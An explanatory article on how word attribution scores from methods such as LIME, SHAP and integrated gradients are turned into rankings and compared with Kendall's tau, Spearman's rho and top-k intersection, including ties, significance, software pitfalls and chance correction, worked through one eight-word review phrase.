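# Comparing word attribution rankings with Kendall's tau and top-k intersection

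## Word attributions and how they become rankings

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a reader cannot tell from their millions of internal numbers why a review was classified as positive. Attribution methods partly explain the result. For one text and one class, they assign each word an attribution score, which measures how much the word raised or lowered the model's output for that class.

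To compare two sets of attribution scores for the same text, researchers commonly sort the words in each set by score and measure how far the resulting attribution rankings agree. Kendall's tau measures how often two rankings put a pair of words in the same order. Top-k intersection is the share of the first k words that two rankings have in common. Both measures start from finished rankings, so the analyst's choices in producing those rankings can affect the result.

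Suppose a classifier labels the phrase "a dull script rescued by truly brilliant acting" positive. One illustrative set of scores for the class "positive", called scores A, is: brilliant .60, rescued .30, dull -.25, truly .15, acting .10, script -.05, by .02, a .01. Under scores A, "brilliant" raised the output most and "dull" lowered it most.

### Four sources of scores

LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), scores words by deleting them. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. A word's score is its coefficient in the linear model. This model keeps only a fixed number of words, so most words in a long text have no score.

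SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory, the Shapley value. Imagine adding the words to an empty input one at a time and noting how far the output moves when "brilliant" arrives. The size of the move depends on which words were there first, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order of arrival (40,320 orders for eight words, which is why practical versions sample). In symbols, the score of word *i* in a text of *M* words is

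$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where *S* runs over all sets of the other words, *f(S)* is the output when only the words in *S* are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, stress that the scores add up: a base value, the output one would expect without knowing any word, plus all the word scores equals the model's actual output.

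Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the network to compute gradients, the rates at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. The method, described in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank baseline to the real text. The baseline sets every word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the network, to zero. The resulting scores sum to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline, and 20 to 300 steps along the path usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference.

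Attention weights are a by-product of the classifier. Many networks build their picture of a text as a weighted average over its words, and the weights can serve as scores without further computation. In the models that Jain and Wallace (2019) tested in *Attention is not Explanation*, a softmax function produces the weights, so they are never negative and always sum to 1. No attention weight can therefore mark "dull" as evidence against "positive". (Whether attention or any of the other three is faithful to what the output depends on is a separate matter.)

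### A score belongs to a class

A word such as "brilliant" has a score only in relation to a particular class. When a classifier has several classes, Ribeiro and colleagues explain each one separately, so a word gets one score per class. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, a paper on a software library for such explanations, give the example of a classifier with six emotions and a sentence that begins "We are thrilled". The model predicts joy, mainly because of "thrilled", but "thrilled" also has a score for each of the other five emotions, including sadness and anger. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, describe the pattern expected from a confident model, in which the telling words have strongly positive scores for the predicted class and strongly negative scores for the rest.

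With two classes and probabilities as output, the second set of scores adds no information. The probability of "negative" is 1 minus the probability of "positive", so SHAP or integrated gradients would give "brilliant" -.60 for "negative" and "dull" +.25. The scores no longer mirror each other if the analyst explains logits, the raw class values before the softmax turns them into probabilities, because a word can raise both logits at once. Poché and colleagues make logits the default in their library because the softmax couples the classes, whereas Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, explains only the probability of the "biased" class. The same method can therefore give different scores for the same model and text, depending on whether the analyst explains probabilities or logits.

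When the model is wrong, researchers must also choose which class to explain. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that most earlier studies explain the top predicted class, and compares this with explaining the loss, which measures error against the correct label. For a misclassified text, the two choices concern different classes, so a comparison that mixes them would show disagreement for that reason alone.

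### From the model's units to words

Neural networks represent each word as an embedding, and gradient methods return one number for each of its dimensions, often hundreds per word, which the analyst has to reduce to one. The two usual ways are the mean and the L2 norm (square every number, add the squares, take the root). Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, use the sum instead, which ranks words in the same order as the mean because every word has the same number of dimensions. The L2 norm is a bigger change because it can't be negative, so it discards whether a word counted for or against the prediction. It may still be worth using. When Atanasova and colleagues tested both options, two of their three gradient methods had some of the worst results with the mean, and they suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences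 between words.

A tokenizer, which cuts text into units for the network, leaves common words whole and breaks rarer ones into fragments called sub-word tokens. *DePass* (2025) shows "Catalonia" split into "Catal" and "onia", and *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) mentions blood pressure readings such as 68/40 that are split into several fragments. Analysts merge the fragments' scores because people reason over whole words, and because two models with different tokenizers would otherwise produce lists with different items. Ghosh adds the scores, which keeps the SHAP property that they sum to the change in output. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum. The third option is averaging. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) objects to both averaging and the maximum as too simple, partly because a run of fragments may be only the beginning of a longer word.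 That objection concerns words a model is still generating, whereas a classifier receives finished text, so the end of each word is clear.

The choice of sum, maximum or mean can move a word up or down the ranking. Suppose the tokenizer cuts "rescued" into two fragments with scores of .20 and .10. The sum is .30, as in scores A, which gives "rescued" the second-largest score in the phrase. The maximum is .20, which puts it behind "dull", whose score has an absolute value of .25. The mean is .15, which ties it with "truly". When all of a word's fragments have negative scores, the maximum picks the weakest. If "dull" were cut into fragments scoring -.20 and -.05, its maximum would be -.05. This matters little for Rönnqvist and colleagues, who also use the maximum, because they want keywords typical of a class and need only the highest scores. But it would distort a ranking meant to show evidence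 against a class.

Repeated words also need a rule. LIME treats a text as a bag of words, without positions, so switching a word off sets its whole count to zero (Lundberg and Lee). A review that contains "not" three times therefore gets one LIME score for "not", while integrated gradients scores each occurrence separately and gives three. Before ranking the words, one has to add the three scores, average them or keep the largest, and use the same rule on both sides of the comparison. Averaging signed scores can hide a word that matters, since +.20 in one place and -.20 in another average to zero. Ghosh, who pools the occurrences of each word over many sentences, reports both the mean signed score and the mean absolute score.

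### Why rankings, and rankings of what

Merging leaves one score per word, but subtracting one set of scores from another is a poor way to compare them because their scales can differ. Attention weights over eight words average .125 whatever the model predicts, SHAP scores for a probability add up to a change of at most 1, and scores for a logit have no fixed limit. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, observe that values from different methods can vary considerably on the same text. They add that scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer, so a fixed cut-off such as .1 does not pick out the same sort of word in a tweet and in a long review.

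One remedy is to rescale the scores. Atanasova and colleagues map every method's scores to the range from 0 to 1 to display them side by side, and *DePass* prints normalised values next to the raw ones for the same purpose. But a rescaled score depends on the extremes, so one very large value pushes all the others towards zero. Ranking avoids this problem because multiplying every score by ten, or applying any other transformation that preserves order, does not change the ranking. However, a ranking does not preserve the distances between scores.

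The case for ranks is strongest when the two sets of scores come from different attribution methods, as in the study by Kamp and colleagues, who compared six methods on one model. Researchers also use the same measures where scale is less of an obstacle, such as when comparing two trainings of the same model. The network's starting values are random, and often the choice of examples is too, so two trainings can reach similar accuracy but produce different scores for the same words. Atanasova and colleagues trained five models per architecture from different random seeds, and could subtract the scores directly because they came from the same method. Rönnqvist and colleagues retrained their model 100 times on random splits of the data.

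Another pair of rankings comes from running a sampling method twice on the same text and model. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run may not reproduce the first. Ribeiro and colleagues call their method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling among the sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. The last common pair comes from an original text and a reworded one, say with "saved" in place of "rescued". The analyst must first decide which word corresponds to which, because the two rankings do not list the same items.

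In the running example, scores B are a second set of scores for the same phrase and class, from another method or another training run. The table shows both sets in both orders. The absolute order ignores minus signs when sorting, and the signed order runs from the highest score to the lowest.

| Rank | A, absolute | A, signed | B, absolute | B, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brilliant .60 | brilliant .60 | brilliant .50 | brilliant .50 |
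| 2 | rescued .30 | rescued .30 | dull -.35 | truly .20 |
| 3 | dull -.25 | truly .15 | truly .20 | rescued .18 |
| 4 | truly .15 | acting .10 | rescued .18 | acting .04 |
| 5 | acting .10 | by .02 | acting .04 | by .03 |
| 6 | script -.05 | a .01 | by .03 | a .02 |
| 7 | by .02 | script -.05 | a .02 | script .01 |
| 8 | a .01 | dull -.25 | script .01 | dull -.35 |

Scores A sum to .88 and scores B sum to .63, so they can't both be exact SHAP explanations of the same output from the same base value. Their rankings can still be compared.

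The absolute order ranks words by how much they moved the output in either direction. "Dull" is near the top, third in A and second in B. The signed order ranks words from those that pushed most towards "positive" to those that pushed most away from it, and "dull" is last in both A and B. A low place in the signed order therefore doesn't mean that a word is unimportant. In A, the word "a" ranks sixth with a score of .01, two places above "dull", although it had almost no effect. Changing the class to "negative" reverses the sign of every score, which reverses the signed order and puts "dull" first but leaves the absolute order unchanged.

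Attention weights and L2 norms have no sign, so they can only be ranked in absolute order, and any scores compared with them must be ranked that way too. When Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out, they took the absolute value of each gradient and measured only the size of the change in the output for each omitted word.

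## Kendall's tau: how often two rankings order a pair of words alike

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of words at a time. In absolute order, "brilliant" comes before "dull" in both scores A and scores B, so these two words are a concordant pair. "Rescued" comes before "dull" in A but after it in B, which makes them a discordant pair. A text of *n* words has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 28 for the eight words of the example. If *C* is the number of concordant pairs, *D* the number of discordant pairs, and no two words have the same score, then

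$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical, -1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when there are as many discordant pairs as concordant ones. It is named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, who proposed it in *A new measure of rank correlation* (Kendall, 1938). Gustav Fechner and others had already discussed it around 1900, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Kendall tau metric*.

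We can count the pairs by hand by listing the words in A's absolute order with their ranks in B: brilliant 1, rescued 4, dull 2, truly 3, acting 5, script 8, by 6, a 7. A pair is discordant if the larger number comes first. Here 4 comes before 2 and 3, and 8 comes before 6 and 7, so the four discordant pairs are "rescued" with "dull" and "truly", and "script" with "by" and "a". The other 24 pairs are concordant, so tau is (24 − 4)/28 = .71.

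In signed order, only "rescued" and "truly" change places, so tau is (27 − 1)/28 = .93. The scores are the same as before, so a reported tau means little unless the researcher says which order it compares. Signed order can also give the lower value. If two methods agree on the size of every score but not on the signs, tau is 1 in absolute order and usually lower in signed order.

Tau can be converted into the probability *p* that both rankings order a randomly chosen pair of words alike. The probability that they order it oppositely is 1 − *p*, and tau is the difference, 2*p* − 1, so *p* = (1 + τ)/2. A tau of .71 means that the rankings agree on 86% of pairs, and a tau of 0 means that they agree on half, as expected by chance. The conversion is useful for values in the middle of the scale, which are hard to judge by eye. Jain and Wallace found an average tau of .37 between attention weights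 and gradients on long film reviews, so the two rankings agreed on a little over two-thirds of pairs on average.

Some researchers instead report the Kendall distance, which is *D*, the number of discordant pairs. It is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Turning A's absolute order into B's takes four swaps, two to move "rescued" down and two to move "script" down. Dividing the distance by the number of pairs gives a share between 0 and 1, here 4/28 = .14, which equals (1 − τ)/2. All pairs have equal weight, so moving "script" past "by" adds as much to the distance as moving "rescued" past "dull", although "by" and "script" hardly affect the output. Weighted versions of tau exist for this reason.

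### Spearman's rho

The main alternative to tau is Spearman's rho, which compares how far each word moves between the rankings. If *d* is the difference between a word's two ranks, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In absolute order, "rescued" and "script" each move two places, and "dull", "truly", "by" and "a" each move one. The squares of these moves add up to 12, so rho is 1 − 72/504 = .86, compared with .71 for tau.

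Rho squares the differences in rank, so one long move lowers it more than several short ones. If four separate pairs of neighbours swap places in a ranking of eight words, there are four discordant pairs, tau is .71, and rho is .90. If instead a single word drops four places and the others stay in order, there are again four discordant pairs and tau is still .71, but rho is only .76. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe tau as more sensitive to local inversions and rho as a measure of global consistency, and they use tau to compare individual explanations and rho for overall trends. The example fits their description, since four swaps between neighbours lower tau by .29 and rho by only .10.

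Rho is usually larger than tau when agreement is positive, so a rho from one study and a tau from another are not comparable. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both for the same data. It ranks language models' answers to a question once with a machine-written scoring guide and once with an expert's, then compares the two rankings. For all 21 systems in the main results, rho is higher than tau-b, a version of tau for rankings with ties. For GPT-5.2, rho is .43 and tau-b is .35.

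Tau's main advantage over rho is that it is easier to interpret. StatsDirect's *Kendall's Rank Correlation*, a help page for statistical software, calls rho satisfactory for testing whether two variables are unrelated but difficult to interpret when the test finds that they are related. Unlike a rho of .86, a tau of .71 can be read directly in terms of pairs. For two quantities with a joint normal distribution and an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of *r*, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives an expected tau of (2/π) arcsin *r*, so a correlation of .71 corresponds to a tau of .50. Attribution scores need not follow a normal distribution, so this conversion is only a rough guide.

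### Ties

The formula for tau assumes that both rankings order every pair of words. A method that scores only some of the words, such as LIME, breaks this assumption. An analyst who needs a complete list can give the unscored words a score of zero, but this leaves them all tied.

Suppose that both methods in the example keep only their three largest scores by absolute value. Scores A are now brilliant .60, rescued .30, dull -.25 and five zeros. Scores B are brilliant .50, dull -.35, truly .20 and five zeros. Of the 28 pairs, 6 are tied in both lists (the pairs among "acting", "script", "by" and "a"), 4 only in A, and 4 only in B. The remaining 14 pairs are tied in neither list, and 12 are concordant and 2 discordant.

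*C* − *D* is therefore 10. What to divide it by is less obvious, and there are three common answers.

| Version | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|
| tau-a | all pairs: 28 | .36 |
| tau-b | √(18 × 18) = 18, where 18 is the number of pairs without a tie in A, and also in B | .56 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | pairs without a tie in either list: 14 | .71 |

In symbols, with *N* for the number of all pairs and *T*ₐ and *T*ᵦ for the numbers of pairs tied in A and in B,

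$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_A)(N-T_B)}}$$

Without ties, all three versions give the same value. (Gamma equals the tau of the full rankings here only by coincidence.)

Each version has a weakness. Tau-a cannot reach 1 when there are ties. For example, comparing the shortened scores A with themselves gives 18/28 = .64. Tau-b gives 1 in that case, but it drops below 1 when only one list has ties. Comparing the shortened scores A with the full scores A gives a tau-b of .80, even though no pair is discordant. This matters when an analyst compares a LIME explanation of ten words with a SHAP explanation of the whole text. Gamma is 1 for the shortened and full scores A, but it can depend on very few pairs. If one method keeps only "brilliant" and the other only "dull", just one pair is ordered in both lists. The lists disagree on that pair, so gamma is -1, while tau-b is -.14.

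In *The treatment of ties in ranking problems*, Kendall (1945) compared two existing ways of handling ties and stated when each is better. Urbano and Marrero (2017) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* that tau-a suits comparing an observer's ranking with a true ranking that has no ties. The observer should have told the items apart, so a tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. Tau-b suits comparing two observers when nobody knows the true order. A tied pair then gives no evidence about whether they agree, so it should not count against them. Two attribution methods are like two observers, so tau-b is normally the right choice. Tau-a would fit an experiment in which the researcher built the classifier and knows which words it depends on most.

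Tau-a is also the average tau over all the ways of breaking the ties, an interpretation Urbano and Marrero credit to Woodbury. In their example with six items, an observer ties three of them. Those three can be ordered in six ways, and the resulting taus range from .2 to .6. Their average is .4, which equals tau-a but doesn't show how widely the taus vary. Tsatsanis (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty due to Ties in Rank Correlation Coefficients*, studies cases like this, where the items should not be tied and the ties only reflect missing information. LIME's zeros are arguably ties of this kind, since a word that LIME leaves out may still have had some effect.

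Other ties are deliberate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proposes an ensemble method, DASH, that ties features within a collinear group, meaning features that carry nearly the same information. It ties them because the paper's central theorem shows that no complete order within such a group can be both stable and fully faithful. Breaking these ties at random would put back an order that DASH leaves out.

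Sorting can also break ties without the analyst noticing. Many sorting functions leave equal items in their original order, which for words is their order in the text. If an analyst turns the shortened scores into ranks from 1 to 8 this way, "a" comes before "script" in both rankings because it comes first in the phrase. All six pairs with a tie in both lists become concordant, and tau is .50 instead of .36 (tau-a) or .56 (tau-b). The software can't correct for the ties because the ranks no longer contain any.

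Near-ties are harder to handle. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which ranks the columns of databases, notes that its scores can be practically identical without being exactly tied. Treating any two scores within .01 of each other as equal would create ties that are not transitive, a problem Urbano and Marrero point out. In scores B, "by" (.03) would tie with "a" (.02), and "a" with "script" (.01), but "by" would not tie with "script".

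### Which version the software returns

The Python library SciPy computes tau-b by default. It also offers tau-c, which uses a different denominator and gives .42 for the shortened scores, but it has no separate tau-a. According to its documentation, tau-b and tau-c both reduce to tau-a when there are no ties. Researchers can compute tau-a with the R package ircor, which has separate functions for tau-a and tau-b. According to the package's manual page *tau*, the first input to the tau-a function should be the true scores.

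Papers therefore do not always compute tau with the formula they print. Mikriukov and colleagues print the formula with all pairs in the denominator but use SciPy, so their values are tau-b wherever there are ties. They report only LIME's top ten features, and their dry bean dataset has 16. If the other six features count as zeros, 15 of the 120 pairs are tied, and two identical explanations would score .875 by the printed formula and 1 in SciPy. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) names tau-b but prints its formula only for the case without ties. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), on evaluating language models, gives both the tau-b formula and the exact SciPy setting.

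SciPy's documentation also writes tau-b's denominator as √((*C* + *D* + *T*)(*C* + *D* + *U*)), where *T* and *U* are the numbers of pairs tied in only the first list and only the second. In the example, both factors are 14 + 4 = 18, as before. Pairs tied in both lists count toward neither *T* nor *U*. Leaving them out is correct in the formula SciPy now documents, though one participant in an old developers' thread, *Possible Error in Kendall's Tau (scipy.stats.stats.kendalltau)*, suspected that it made SciPy's tau-b behave like tau-a. Adding them to both *T* and *U* would lower the example's result from .56 to .42.

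Ties also complicate converting τ_b to a distance. *MCIR* (2026), a paper on another explanation method, defines the disagreement between two rankings as (1 − τ_b)/2. With ties, this is no longer the share of pairs in opposite order. For the shortened scores it gives .22, although only 2 of the 28 pairs, or .07, are discordant.

### How far from zero is far?

Two rankings with nothing in common will rarely give a tau of exactly 0. To find out how far from 0 they tend to fall, Kendall compared one ranking with every possible ranking of the same items. Over all of them, tau averages 0, and if there are no ties its variance is

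$$\operatorname{Var}(\tau) = \frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

The standard deviation is .29 for 8 words, .16 for 20 words and .05 for 200 words. A tau of .25 could therefore easily arise by chance in an 8-word phrase but is very unlikely to in a 200-word review.

A p-value turns this comparison into a probability. In the running example, 285 of the 40,320 possible orders of eight words have four or fewer discordant pairs with a given ranking, and another 285 have four or fewer with its exact reverse. The p-value for a tau of .71 is therefore 570/40,320, or .014. At the usual 5% level, a tau for eight words is significant if it is at least .64 or at most -.64. For more than ten words, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics recommends a normal approximation, which puts the cutoff at about .32 for 20 words and .09 for 200, again in either direction. With four words, even identical rankings are not significant,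 because the identical and reversed orders are two of only 24 possible orders, which gives a p-value of .083.

The p-value depends so much on text length that it is a poor guide to how closely two rankings agree. Jain and Wallace, who compared attention with gradients, note that the share of significant texts largely depends on input length. In short film-review sentences, which average 19 tokens, the mean tau for negative texts was .40, and tau was significant in 59% of texts. In full film reviews, which average 179 tokens, the mean was slightly lower, at .37, but practically every text was significant. In CNN news articles, which average 761 tokens, the mean was only .20, but 99% were significant. By the formula, a tau of .20 is four times the threshold for significance at 761 tokens, but well below the threshold at 19 tokens.

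The p-value also tests a weak hypothesis, that the two rankings are unrelated. Hardly anyone expects two explanations of the same prediction to be unrelated, so evidence against this hypothesis adds little. Suppose two methods agree only on which 10 of a text's 20 words matter more, and order the words within each half at random. The 100 pairs with one word from each half are all concordant, and the other 90 cancel out on average, so the expected tau is 100/190 = .53. This is clearly significant, even though the methods agree only by chance on the order of the ten most important words. The p-value also doesn't test whether either ranking is faithful to the classifier, since two methods with the same fault can agree.

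It is also a mistake to use the standard deviation for unrelated rankings as a margin of error, as in ".71 plus or minus .29", because the variance formula holds only when all rankings are equally likely. Hoffding (1947), in *On the Distribution of the Rank Correlation Coefficient Tau When the Variates Are Not Independent*, showed that when the two quantities are related, the distribution still approaches a normal curve but depends on how likely items are to be concordant, in threes as well as in pairs. To see how much tau varies in practice, one can compute it for many texts and report the spread, as Jain and Wallace did.

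The standard test also assumes that the rankings have no ties and that the sample is large, and attributions can violate both assumptions. *The Distribution of Kendall Tau-Coefficient of Rank Correlation in Rankings Containing Ties* (Sillitto, 1947) extended Kendall's variance formula, which requires rankings without ties, to cases where one ranking has them. When there are ties, SciPy uses a large-sample approximation instead of computing an exact p-value. This approximation is a poor fit for a short sentence with mostly zero scores.

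The other assumption is that the items are independent observations. The online encyclopedia MathWorld reports an extreme case, which Xie and Zhu proved in 2026, involving two unrelated random walks. In a random walk, each value is the last one plus a random step. The variance of tau between the two walks stays near .108 however long they are, so with long enough walks the usual test gives a significant result for almost every pair. Word scores are not random walks, but neighbouring words in a phrase may share credit for an effect. To the extent that they do, a text of 200 words holds less evidence than the formula assumes.

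### Passing word positions instead of scores

SciPy's tau function takes two lists and treats the numbers in the same place as belonging to the same item. The right input is the two lists of scores, with the words in the same order in both (and with minus signs removed for an absolute comparison). The scores don't need to be ranked first. But SciPy's documentation describes the inputs as "arrays of rankings", and a programmer may read this as the words' positions in the text sorted by score, which is what a standard sorting function (argsort in Python) returns. Using those lists as input produces a plausible but wrong tau.

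In a three-word text, one method might rank word 2 first, then word 3, then word 1, which gives the list (2, 3, 1), while another gives (1, 3, 2). These orders are exact reversals, so tau should be -1. If the programmer passes these lists to a function that computes tau, it treats 2 and 1, the first numbers in each, as two scores for the same item, although they stand for different words. It finds two concordant pairs and one discordant pair, and returns +.33. The correct lists give each word's rank, in word order: (3, 1, 2) for the first method and (1, 3, 2) for the second. All three pairs are then discordant, so tau is -1.

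In the running example, the same error lowers the absolute tau from .71 to .29. That value looks plausible, so a researcher could easily report it as evidence that two methods disagree. Comparing a list of scores with a list of ranks, where 1 is the most important word, reverses the sign of tau, here giving -.71.

Simple tests can miss the index error. Two identical rankings give 1 whether the programmer passes positions or scores. The result is also correct whenever one of the rankings follows the order of the text, so a toy example whose scores fall from the first word to the last won't reveal the error. The three-word case above is a better test because only the correct call returns -1.

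## Top-k intersection: how many of the most important words are shared

Kendall's tau gives every pair of words equal weight, but people who read an explanation mostly look at the words with the largest scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 21 said that the set of top features was the most critical information they relied on, and that they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. Top-k intersection compares only these words. If *A*ₖ and *B*ₖ are the sets of the first *k* words in two rankings, then

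$$O_k = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

The value is 0 when the two sets share no words and 1 when they are the same. Krishna and colleagues call this measure feature agreement.

In the running example, "brilliant" comes first in the absolute order of both scores A and scores B, so the value for *k* = 1 is 1. For *k* = 2, A has "brilliant" and "rescued" while B has "brilliant" and "dull", which gives .50. For *k* = 3, the sets share "brilliant" and "dull", which gives .67. For *k* = 4, both sets consist of "brilliant", "rescued", "dull" and "truly", so the value is 1 again. An analyst could therefore report that the methods half agree or agree perfectly, depending on whether they chose *k* = 2 or *k* = 4.

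In signed order, the score at *k* = 3 is 1, because both sets contain "brilliant", "rescued" and "truly". "Dull" is left out of the comparison because it is last in both signed rankings. A signed top *k* normally covers only the evidence for the class. Krishna and colleagues note that researchers typically select the top features by absolute value, but Kamp and colleagues define their top *k* as the tokens with the highest attribution values, which, read literally, means signed order.

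### The Jaccard index and other names

Many papers divide the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two sets together, instead of by *k*. This is the Jaccard index, *J*. Two sets of *k* words that share *r* words contain 2*k* − *r* different words, so

$$J = \frac{r}{2k-r} = \frac{O}{2-O}$$

For *k* = 3 in the example, the Jaccard index *J* is 2/4 = .50, while the top-k intersection is .67. The Jaccard index is lower than the top-k intersection by up to .17, except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal.

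The names do not reliably show which measure a paper uses. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, cite Krishna and colleagues on disagreement between methods, but compare the top 20 tokens with the Jaccard index. *MCIR* defines "top-K disagreement" as 1 − *J*. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) reports "Top-k Jaccard overlaps" under the symbol *O*ₖ. Kamp and colleagues introduce agreement@k, which for two methods equals *k* divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined, or (1 + *J*)/2. It gives .75 for the example with *k* = 3 and .50 for two sets with no word in common.

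The difference matters when a study sets a threshold. *XU-RS* (2026), a paper on explaining the uncertainty of language models, requires repeated calculations to have a mean overlap of at least .75 among the 20 highest-ranked tokens. That is 15 shared tokens if overlap is the number shared divided by *k*, and about 17 if it is the Jaccard index.

Readers can convert *O* to *J* exactly for a single text, but not for an average over texts. Suppose two rankings have an *O* of 1 on one text and 0 on another. The averages of *O* and *J* are both .50. If *O* is instead .50 on both texts, its average is still .50, but the average *J* is .33.

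### How much overlap arises by chance

Two unrelated rankings share some of their top words by chance. Suppose A's top *k* words are fixed and B's are drawn at random from the text's *n* words. Each of B's *k* words has a *k*/*n* probability of being in A's set, so the expected number of shared words is *k*²/*n*. Dividing by *k* gives a chance level of *k*/*n*.

For *k* = 3 and *n* = 8, this is .38. Of the 56 possible sets of three words from eight, 16 share at least two words with a given set of three. An overlap of at least .67, as in the example, would therefore arise by chance 29% of the time.

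A large *k* also raises the lowest possible score. Krishna and colleagues use *k* = 5 on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending that has seven features. Any two sets of five must share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below .60, and two random rankings would average .71.

Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, corrects for chance by measuring how far the overlap exceeds its expected value, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

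$$O_k^{\text{corr}} = \frac{O_k - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

The corrected score is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for unrelated rankings, whatever the value of *k*. When Kuncheva compared ten random rankings, the Jaccard index rose with *k* while the corrected score stayed near 0. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) says these two measures appear to be the most widely accepted for top-k lists, although only Kuncheva's corrects for chance.

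In the running example, the correction lowers the value for *k* = 3 from .67 to .47.

| *k* | Shared words | Top-k intersection | Jaccard index | Chance level (*k*/*n*) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | .13 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | .50 | .33 | .25 | .33 |
| 3 | 2 | .67 | .50 | .38 | .47 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | .50 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | .63 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | .83 | .71 | .75 | .33 |
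| 7 | 6 | .86 | .75 | .88 | -.14 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined |

For *k* = 7, the overlap of .86 is slightly below chance, even though it looks high. Each set leaves out a different word ("a" in A, "script" in B), so the overlap is the lowest possible for seven words out of eight.

The corrected score is the same as Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two judges who sort items into categories. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) applies kappa to reviewers who include or exclude studies, and a ranking similarly includes or excludes words from its top *k*. Kappa is (*p*₀ − *p*꜀)/(1 − *p*꜀), where *p*₀ is the observed share of items on which the judges agree and *p*꜀ is the share expected by chance. If the sets share *r* words, the rankings disagree on 2(*k* − *r*) words, so 1 − *p*₀ = 2(*k* − *r*)/*n*. By chance they would disagree on a share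 of 1 − *p*꜀ = 2(*k*/*n*)(1 − *k*/*n*). Therefore

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_c} = 1-\frac{n(k-r)}{k(n-k)} = \frac{r/k-k/n}{1-k/n}$$

which is the corrected score, since *r*/*k* is *O*ₖ. In the example with *k* = 3, the rankings agree on six of the eight words: two that both include and four that both leave out. So *p*₀ is .75, *p*꜀ is .53, and kappa is .47.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, similarly prove that for more than two sets of equal size, the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs is Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for several judges. They also adopt a scale on which values below .40 are poor, values from .40 to .75 are intermediate to good, and higher values are excellent. The example's .47 would count as intermediate, but that label means little for a single eight-word phrase, given how often chance alone produces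 the same overlap.

### Choosing k

Most studies fix *k* in advance, but the values vary widely. Among the earlier studies that Kamp and colleagues review, one used *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 to look for specific shortcut cues, and another used *k* = 6 for a fraud analysis task. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues use *k* = 20.

A fixed *k* covers a larger share of a short text than of a long one, so agreement tends to be higher on short texts. Kamp and colleagues call this sentence length bias. The texts in their dataset range from 5 to 113 tokens and average 21. With *k* = 4, the chance level is .80 for the shortest text, .19 for one of average length and .04 for the longest. Average overlap can therefore differ between datasets with different text lengths even if the methods agree equally well beyond chance.

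Setting *k* to a percentage of each text's length removes this difference. With 25%, the chance level is about .25 for every text. Krishna and colleagues set *k* to 25% of the average text length in a news dataset, but this gives *k* = 11 for every text, so the bias remains. A percentage is awkward for long documents, because a quarter of a 760-word article is 190 words, far more than anyone would read as an explanation.

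Kamp and colleagues proposed choosing *k* separately for each sentence and attribution method. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each text and method, they then counted the words that scored higher than both their neighbours and above the average for the text. The number of these peaks is the dynamic *k*.

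In their worked examples, the highlighted words are the peaks, which need not be the *k* highest-scoring words. In the running example, the peaks of the absolute scores are "dull", "rescued" and "brilliant" in both A and B, so they match perfectly, while the ordinary top-three intersection is only .67. "Truly" is third in B, but it isn't a peak because it stands next to "brilliant", which has a higher score. Using peaks suits a reader who wants one highlight per phrase, but it can leave out a word that is important on its own.

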